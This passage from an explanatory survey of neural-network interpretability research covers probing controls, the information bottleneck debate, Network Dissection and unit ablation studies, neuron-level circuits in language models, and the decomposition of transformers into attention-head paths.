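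The same reasoning undermines probing as a measure of how much information vectors contain. Pimentel and colleagues argued that BERT, another language model that produces a vector for each word, almost certainly never gives two sentences the same sequence of vectors (ignoring the rounding of numbers in a computer), so the whole sequence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They proposed comparing BERT's vectors with a baseline that keeps only the identity of each word, to measure how much the context adds. For parts of speech, they estimated that BERT's vectors were more informative than the baseline in only five of eleven languages.

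The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Strong probes are right for estimating how much information a representation contains, but for a whole layer that amount is rarely in doubt. The more interesting question is how accessible the information is, which depends on how it is read. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made this specific by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising a label for each word therefore increases the total, and in their experiments the result did not require the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

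Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning leads to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes score higher than this control, so position alone doesn't explain their accuracy.

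### Readable information that the network does not use

Later layers can use only the information about the input that is present at the cut, but they may not use all of it. Two experiments from 2020 showed how often probes can mislead researchers about whether the network uses the information they detect.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version on 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and another on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then used a probe to read the tense of new sentences from each network, a test on which guessing would score 50%. In one typical design, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the other.

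Much of that information came from the word vectors, which another system had already learned from large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on ordinary pairs starting from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe of a network can therefore detect information learned in an earlier training task.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a form of ablation to test directly whether BERT uses a property that a probe can detect. They trained a linear probe for the property on the vectors from BERT's last layer before word prediction, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with a new probe each time until no probe did better than always choosing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the reduced vectors. As a control, they deleted the same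 number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words predicted correctly before (%) | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
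| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe of BERT finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always choosing the most common label. Yet deleting that information does not harm BERT's word prediction, while deleting part-of-speech information harms it a great deal. Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no relation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much BERT depends on it, though six is a small number for a correlation.

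The random control matters most for grammatical relations, where deleting 738 random directions already destroys nearly all of BERT's accuracy. Most of the damage in that row therefore comes from the number of directions deleted. The result for phrases depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it does in the table. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries at this layer, or it may have already used them in earlier layers. The method deletes only information that linear probes can find.

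*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments to support a rule that researchers should establish separately what a network represents and what it uses.

### The dispute over the information bottleneck

Another group of researchers wanted to use the quantity of information itself to explain why deep networks learn well. They took up the information bottleneck of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, which looks for a representation T that minimises

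I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where Y is the correct answer and β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. In the example with two digits, let the task be to say whether they differ, and let β be 2. The raw digits score 2 − 2 = 0, the hidden layer scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and a representation that keeps only the answer scores 1 − 2 = −1, the best of the three. The ideal layer discards everything about the input that has no bearing on the answer.

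Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this to deep networks in 2015. According to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), they predicted that training would have two phases, in which layers first gain information about the answer and then lose irrelevant information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small networks to sort strings of 12 binary digits into two classes, and plotted each layer during training as a point with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other. The layers first gained information about the answer, and then I(X;T) shrank over a much longer period. They took this compression to be a reason deep networks generalise, that is, do well on examples they haven't trained on.

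Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, divided the theory into three claims: that training has these two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that compression results from the randomness of the usual training method, which estimates each change in the weights from a small sample of the data. They concluded that none of the three holds in general. Networks with ReLU units showed no compression phase and still generalised well, and compression also appeared when each change was computed from the full data set. They conceded, and repeated in the 2019 version of the article, that hidden layers do compress parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, but this happens while the layers are fitting the data and not in a later phase.

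The type of unit can affect estimates of information because researchers commonly sort activations into bins and treat all values in one bin as equal. The tanh function, which many earlier networks used as their nonlinearity, squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose three inputs give a unit the sums 0.5, 1 and 2. Its outputs are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, which fall in three different bins of width 0.1, so the estimate is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If training makes the unit's weights five times as large, the sums become 2.5, 5 and 10, and all three outputs fall in a single bin, between 0.98 and 1. The estimate drops to zero although the outputs still differ. A ReLU unit would output 2.5, 5 and 10, which fall in three different bins, so the estimate would stay at 1.58 bits.

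The problem is more fundamental than the choice of bins. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) explains that the true value of I(X;T) is infinite for an ordinary network that computes without randomness on continuous inputs. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a smooth layer can preserve infinitely many of them. A plot that shows I(X;T) rising and falling therefore mostly shows how the activations cluster, as measured by a particular estimator.

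Nothnagel and Geiger avoided this by studying networks whose units output only 0 or 1, so that the information is finite. Even then, their estimates from 10,000 test images were reliable only for layers of up to about 10 units, which have 1,024 possible patterns. In larger layers, nearly every image produces its own pattern, and the estimate stays near log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits whatever the true value is. By this standard, many earlier plots, including some of binary networks, were unreliable.

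Within these limits they trained 375 networks on four data sets. Most experiments showed compression, with I(X;T) ending at least 25% below its highest value. One layer finished only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that by then it produced about one pattern for each of the ten digit classes. But in the examples they plotted, I(X;T) was highest in the first round of training, because random weights produce random patterns. These networks therefore did not show the initial rise seen in networks with continuous activations.

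Compression was not reliably associated with higher accuracy either. Nothnagel and Geiger compared the two in 19 combinations of task, design and layer. The more compressed networks were significantly more accurate in 4 combinations and significantly less accurate in 12, and the other 3 showed no clear relation. (Two of the 12 concern layers slightly too large for a reliable estimate.) Compression lowers I(X;T) whether a layer discards irrelevant information or information needed for the task.

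Other recent work leaves the first claim open. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists later studies that found compression, including one with ReLU units on tasks with irrelevant information and another in VGG16, a standard image network. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimating information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the objective and reports clear compression phases where the original version shows none. This may be a better theory, but a fall in a newly defined quantity does not confirm what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed about I(X;T). Compression does occur in some networks, but the claim that it explains good generalisation has held up poorly.

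Mutual information has a further drawback as a guide to dividing a network into parts. It stays the same under any invertible transformation, a property that *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* counts among its strengths. If h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ replace h₁ and h₂ in the small example, the layer still carries 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about whether the digits differ, although both units now compute something else. A more complex invertible transformation could make every linear probe fail without changing either figure. Measurements of this kind can describe a whole layer, but they give no reason to prefer one set of units or directions within it to another.

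## Single units as the parts to explain, from 2013

A layer carries the same information whichever set of axes describes it, so the reason to study single units has to be that they are easier to understand than other directions. Early studies of large image networks disagreed on whether they are. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), reported that single units in the upper layers were no easier to interpret than random weighted combinations of units. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), had people judge the units of a scene-classification network and found that some behaved as object detectors, including one that responded to table lamps. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, almost any direction in that layer would have shown something as recognisable as the lamps.

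### Slicing a layer's activations

In an image network, several things could count as the single part to explain. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's activations as a block with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the channel. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this block measures 14 × 14 × 512.

| Part | What it contains | Number in this layer | Drawback |
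|---|---|---|---|
| Single activation | one channel at one position | 100,352 | too many to inspect |
| Position | all channels at one place | 196 | hides which channels responded |
| Channel | one filter's response over the whole image | 512 | hides where it responded |
| Group | a weighted set of positions and channels | the researcher decides | fits one image only |

A block with three positions and three channels shows what gets lost:

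| | "Ear" channel | "Snout" channel | "Grass" channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The totals by position (6, 3 and 3) show where the layer responded most, and the totals by channel (3, 6 and 3) show what it responded to, but neither shows what it responded to at each position. Olah and colleagues formed groups using non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a few combinations of channels that add up to approximately the whole table. Two are enough here. One combines ear and snout in the ratio 1:2, with strength 2 at position 1 and strength 1 at position 2, and a person might call it "dog's head". The other is grass at position 3. In the VGG-16 layer, six such groups would take 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352.

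The groups must be recomputed for every image, so they suit explanations of a single prediction. To describe what a network represents in general, researchers need parts that stay the same from image to image, and the channel is the obvious candidate. Olah and colleagues warned against reducing a channel to a word, since GoogLeNet, the network they used, has several channels for floppy ears that seem to differ in the ears' length, droopiness and surroundings. They picked GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so their examples don't show how common such channels are.

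### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced impressions of this kind with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. Their method treats each channel as if it were only a detector for the pixels that show some concept, and scores how well it detects them.

1. Collect labelled images. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".
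2. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
4. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its label map and mark the pixels above the threshold.
5. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
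6. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

In symbols, with M for the marked pixels and L for the labelled ones, added up over the images,

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total, 1,500 pixels have the label "lamp", and 500 are in both sets. The union is 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 500/2,000, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues scored a whole layer by counting the different concepts that had a detector, so ten lamp units would count once.

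The cut-off of 0.04 is low, since marked and labelled areas of equal size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. But 0.04 is still about 16 times the score expected by chance for two areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A unit with a low score can also be useful. In a later study of VGG-16, a unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for aeroplanes could be used to distinguish photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), although the network had been trained only on scene labels.

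The fixed threshold limits some scores. A unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels cannot score above 0.02 for a colour that covers a quarter of them, even if every pixel it marks has that colour. A unit also scores badly if it responds to something people would recognise but Broden has no label for.

### Detectors by layer and network

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, compared the method's labels with human descriptions of units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. People described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. The units in the third column of the table are those whose description other people accepted, and the last two columns give the share of positive votes for the labels of these units.

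| Layer | Units | With an accepted description | Colour or texture | Material | Part, object or scene | Votes for human labels | Votes for the method's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 2 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 2 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 9 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 8 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

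People accepted a description for about three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer. The method's labels did worse than human labels at every layer, and worst at the first layer, where Broden had few suitable concepts.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the IoU rule to count concepts in VGG-16. They set the threshold at 1% instead of 0.5% and used a segmentation program instead of human labels. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25).

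ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet's lead comes partly from its size, since VGG had the most concepts per unit. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several things in it. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colours as input.

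Zhou and colleagues also followed units while they retrained an AlexNet from recognizing objects to recognizing scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Towell and Shavlik had assumed that training would not change a unit's meaning much, but this held for only about half of these units.

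### The rotation test

Network Dissection made it possible to test the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random directions are as interpretable as units. If they are, replacing the units with random directions should leave about as many detectors as before. The number should fall if training has lined concepts up with the units.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They drew a rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space uniformly at random and replaced the layer's output f(x) with Qf(x), so each new axis was a weighted combination of all 256 units. When they scored these axes as if they were units, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also increased the rotation in steps from none to the full Q, and the number fell as the rotation grew.

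The rotation removes no information. If g stands for the layers above, a network that first undoes the rotation, g(Qᵀr), gives the same outputs as the original. Zhou and colleagues also checked that layers could be trained on the rotated activations. They froze the convolutional part of a network and retrained the three layers above it from fresh weights. Accuracy was 51.9% after retraining on the original activations and 51.7% after retraining on rotated ones, compared with 50.3% for the original network. Ten repetitions of the full rotation on two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, also lowered the number of detectors. The scene network, which started with more detectors, lost more of them.

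The result is strong evidence against the claim that units and random directions are equally interpretable, at least for this layer and these concepts. For some rotated axes, such as one that matched heads, the few most activating patches looked consistent, but the IoU over the whole data set was low. Someone who judged by the top patches could have mistaken such an axis for a good detector, which may explain part of the disagreement.

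The test does not show that units are the best directions to study. A random rotation mixes all 256 units, so it almost never produces a direction that combines just two or three related ones. Such a direction could match a concept better than any single unit, and finding it would take a deliberate search.

### Why the axes can matter

A rotation of two units shows what could make training favour one set of axes. Suppose that two units have the sums h₁ = 3 and h₂ = −1 before the nonlinearity, and that a unit in the next layer reads them with the weights 2 and 1. The rotated axes are

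r₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and r₂ = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

and rotating the weights in the same way gives 2 and −1.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Weights of the next unit | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Its sum if there is no nonlinearity | 6 − 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Activations after a ReLU | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Its sum after a ReLU | 6 | 2 |

Without a nonlinearity, the next unit gets 5 either way, and the results match for every other input too. The two sets of axes are therefore equivalent, and nothing in training favors putting a concept on one rather than the other. With a ReLU, the results differ, because it sets a different quantity to zero on the rotated axes. Changing the next layer's weights would not generally remove this difference. On the original axes, the sums (3, −1) and (3, −2) both become (3, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both.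 On the rotated axes, they become (1, 0) and (0.2, 0), which are still distinct.

A set of axes that the network's operations single out in this way is called a privileged basis. (In a transformer's residual stream, hardly anything singles out the axes.) A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to align with units during training but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers still have to measure the alignment. The rotation test does this without changing what the network computes, because the layers above undo the rotation and every ReLU still acts on the original axes.

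Training methods can weaken the alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer, considerably reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet, while accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training, but did not test this.

### Selectivity and importance

A unit can match a concept well and still contribute little to the output. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues removed units from trained networks and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes them as finding that removing class-selective units did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others.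 *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) likewise reported that highly selective units were not critical to how well a network generalises.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage that removing a unit does to a single class. In a network with 365 equally common classes, a unit whose removal destroyed one class completely would lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. The 2018 reply therefore measured the damage class by class. According to a summary in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), the reply found that a few units dominate the accuracy of particular classes.

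Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied one such class, ski resorts, in detail in VGG-16. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much this reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. Then they removed sets of units and tested the network on new images, without retraining it.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
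|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Twenty units thus provide nearly all of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and removing them barely changes its overall accuracy. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing the top 20 units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered average accuracy on the class by only 3.6 points.

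These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because matching a visual concept is a different property from responding to one output class, although units with either property have been called "interpretable". A snow detector is not selective for one class, since snow appears in many kinds of scene. With 512 units and 365 classes, the average unit must be among the 20 most important for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that matched concepts best were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched less well.

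The classifier experiment chose units by their effect and then looked at what they detect. Bau and colleagues reversed this order with an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its units are active before the picture exists and help produce what appears in it. In a generator of church scenes, the researchers selected the 20 units whose activity best matched trees in the finished pictures and set that activity to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

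They then forced 20 door units to high values at chosen places. This usually produced a door of a suitable size and style on a building, but almost nothing on a tree or in the sky. In this network, the concept a unit matched did predict its effect, though the effect also depended on the surroundings. Almost half of the tree area survived, so other units must produce trees as well. Likewise, a generator of kitchen pictures often produced large windows without any activity in a unit that specialised in windows.

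Later results are mixed. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle removed units selective for categories such as faces or scenes from networks trained without labels, which selectively impaired recognition. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports the opposite for small recurrent networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Single directions carried information about motion and colour, but removing them lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% in all ten networks. Only subspaces of several dimensions captured what the networks used.

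Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, compared category-selective units in networks with category-selective areas of the human brain. They found such units in all the pretrained networks among their 35 models, and in none of the untrained ones. For 515 images, the average responses of the selective brain areas had a median correlation of 0.71 between people, compared with 0.56 between the networks' selective units and the human areas. No network reached the level of agreement between people. They also removed units from the networks and found that the selective ones were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses.

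Hu and colleagues cite a related preprint by the same two researchers as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for a task. The removal experiment in the conference abstract measured how well a network predicts brain activity, so it can't settle the dispute over accuracy. Hu and colleagues' broader advice, to treat the single unit as a hypothesis, fits the mixed evidence better. They recommend that a researcher who finds a selective unit also check whether the rest of the layer can do the same job without it.

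### Testing the explanation of a unit

A label such as "dog detector" is a claim about which inputs activate a unit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed that many common ways of checking such claims cannot detect obvious errors. They wrote the checks used in 19 studies in the same form, as a comparison between two lists. For every input, one list gives how strongly the unit responds and the other gives whether the concept is present.

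Their example is a unit that responds to pets. Shown pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active on the first three. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that show the concept, and precision is the share of the pictures showing the concept that activate the unit.

| Proposed label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
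| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three measures, only IoU gives the label "pet" the highest score for a unit that responds to pets. Recall gives the same score to "animal", which is too general, and precision gives the same score to "dog" and "cat", which are too specific.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any scoring method. They started from the correct labels for a unit's concept and either deleted half of them at random or doubled their number by also labeling random inputs. Both changes make the labels worse, so the score should drop. The table shows how often it dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for real neurons in image and language networks.

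| Scoring method | Drops when half the labels are missing | Drops when there are twice as many labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Only five of the 18 methods passed both these tests and the matching tests on simulated neurons: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity and two others designed for rare events. Most failures came from rare concepts. If 10 inputs in 100,000 show a concept, wrongly labelling 10 more as showing it lowers accuracy by only 0.0001 but cuts the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

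The main score in Network Dissection therefore passes. The votes that supported its labels are weaker evidence, because people saw only the patches that activated a unit most. Such votes measure a form of recall, so "animal" would pass as the label of a unit that responds only to dogs. Researchers also apply the correlation method with half the inputs chosen for high activation to neurons in language models.

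Oikarinen and colleagues then compared the methods on units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outscored every wrong one, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. IoU probably does worse than correlation because it reduces each activation to "high" or "not high". Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, and none of these methods measures how a unit affects the output.

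Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are hard to label. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the label "cat" is too narrow, and a method that does not check for missing labels will not reveal this. Researchers often attribute such units to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Neurons in language models

Polysemantic units led many researchers to switch from neurons to learned features when explaining language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned that decision in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how many neurons it takes to account for one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers.

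The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The model should score "does" higher than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", and lower after "The athletes that the managers like". Arora and colleagues measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this difference, left the top ones unchanged and set all other MLP neurons to their average values.

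Faithfulness and completeness measure how well the chosen neurons account for the behaviour. Suppose the difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when all the MLP neurons are set to their averages. If the difference is 3.8 when only the chosen neurons work normally, their faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If it is 0.2 when only the chosen neurons are set to their averages, their completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. An ideal set would have a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. With about 200 neurons, both measures were nearly ideal.

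Two choices made this result possible. The first was to measure neurons before the MLP layer mixes their values. The layer applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, then multiplies the results by a table of weights, which mixes them. Earlier comparisons had treated the mixed outputs as the neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer parts when they used the values before the mixing. They suggest this is because, as in the two-unit example, the nonlinearity singles out the axes before the mixing, but nothing does so after it.

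The second was how to estimate influence. The estimate for a neuron is the change in its activation between the singular and plural sentence, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages this rate over several intermediate activation values. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds part of each nonlinear operation fixed at its current value so that the rest becomes linear. RelP needed one backward pass through the network, while their version of Integrated Gradients needed ten, and it closed the remaining gap between neurons and the learned features of sparse autoencoders. They used the simplified model only to choose neurons, then tested those neurons in the original model.

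The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each word position, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. It doesn't include attention heads. It also leaves out any neuron that contributes the same thing to every sentence, because neurons outside the 200 are kept at their average values instead of being set to zero. The 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural, but not for everything the model needs to produce a verb.

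A set of neurons can also be small without being understandable to a person. Arora and colleagues addressed this with a second task, in which the model must name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing these neurons.

A small set of neurons that works may also not be the only one. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes checks for claims that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour, in this case a language model's false statements. The first check compares the chosen neurons with those outside the set. If more than about 30% of the chosen neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set, the method may have picked one of several equivalent sets. The second repeats the search on resampled training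 data and divides the number of neurons found by both of two searches by the number found by either. The result should average at least 0.7, so two searches that each return 100 neurons would have to agree on at least 83. The third multiplies the neurons' activations by 0, 1 or 2 to see whether the behaviour changes with them.

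## How transformers changed the natural parts, 2021 to 2025

In an image network, each layer turns one grid of channels into the next, so layers and channels are the obvious parts to study. A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers. Each attention layer is made up of several attention heads, and each MLP layer applies a wide row of neurons to each token position separately. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues rewrote the mathematics of this architecture to find parts that a person could study one at a time. They worked mainly with models that had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, because they had made little progress with MLP neurons.

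### A running sum

At each token position, a transformer starts with an embedding, a vector that stands for the token. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After n layers, the vector is

xₙ = x₀ + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer n)

This sum is the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a table of weights, and writes to it by adding a vector that comes out of another table. At the end, a last table turns the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next. ResNets also add, but they apply nonlinearities to the running sum, so the contributions of earlier blocks do not survive as separate terms. In a transformer they do. (Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it, complicates this picture, but Elhage and colleagues could merge everything except a single scaling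 factor into the neighbouring weights.)

An attention head works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the vector at every position j by a table W_V, which gives a value vector vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. For each position i, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The weights Aᵢⱼ form the attention pattern, which the head gets by comparing position i with the positions up to and including i.
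3. It multiplies the average by a table W_O and adds W_O rᵢ to the stream at position i.

The pattern A determines where information moves from, while W_V and W_O determine what moves. Textbooks usually describe the third step for all heads at once: the layer joins the vectors r¹, r², … end to end and multiplies them by one large table. Cutting that table into one block per head gives the same result as a sum:

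[W_O¹ W_O² …] · [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + …

Suppose two heads produce the numbers 2 and 3, and their blocks are the columns (1, 0) and (1, −1). The layer then writes 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, −1) = (5, −3). The first head contributes (2, 0) and the second contributes (3, −3), and a researcher can delete one contribution without changing the other. Because this split is exact, the head is a natural candidate for a part.

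Addition also connects layers that are far apart. An early layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so multiplying the early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 writes along (1, 2), and two neurons in layer 30 read the stream with the weights (2, 1) and (2, −1). The virtual weights are 4 and 0. If the layer 3 neuron has an activation of 5, it adds 20 to the input sum of the first layer 30 neuron and nothing to that of the second, before any rescaling. Virtual weights cover only this direct route, and the layers in between may also read the early neuron's output and respond to it.

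### Exact parts in unmanageable numbers

Elhage and colleagues used the same additive structure to split a whole model into paths. They ran the model once to record its attention patterns, then treated those patterns as fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the remaining operations are all linear, so the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

In one layer with 12 heads, information at a position can either stay in the stream or go through one of the heads, which makes 13 routes. Two such layers multiply:

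(1 + 12) × (1 + 12) = 1 + 24 + 144 = 169

In a two-layer attention-only transformer with 12 heads per layer, one path goes straight from embedding to logits, 24 go through one head, and 144 go through a head in each layer. A path through two heads acts like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the combination fetches information from two tokens back.

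| Heads on the path | Paths in 2 layers of 12 heads | Paths in 12 layers of 12 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 or more | – | about 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| All | 13² = 169 | 13¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³ |

For two layers, the list of paths is short enough to be useful. Elhage and colleagues measured the joint effect of all paths of one length by running the model repeatedly with the recorded attention patterns. In the first run, they saved the heads' outputs but did not add them to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the next run, they added the saved outputs, which allowed paths through one head, and each later run allowed paths through one more. In their two-layer model, the 144 paths through two heads had little effect together, so they could concentrate on the other 25.

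For twelve layers, the list of paths is too long to be useful. Reading it at one path per second would take over 700,000 years, and about three quarters of the paths go through 11 or 12 heads. The paths add up exactly to the output, but the network computes that output in twelve steps, so the explanation is far longer than what it explains. The if-then rules of the 1990s had the same problem, since merging them across layers also multiplied their number. Even a single path can be unwieldy. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table that links every token a head might read to every token it might promote has 2.5 billion entries.

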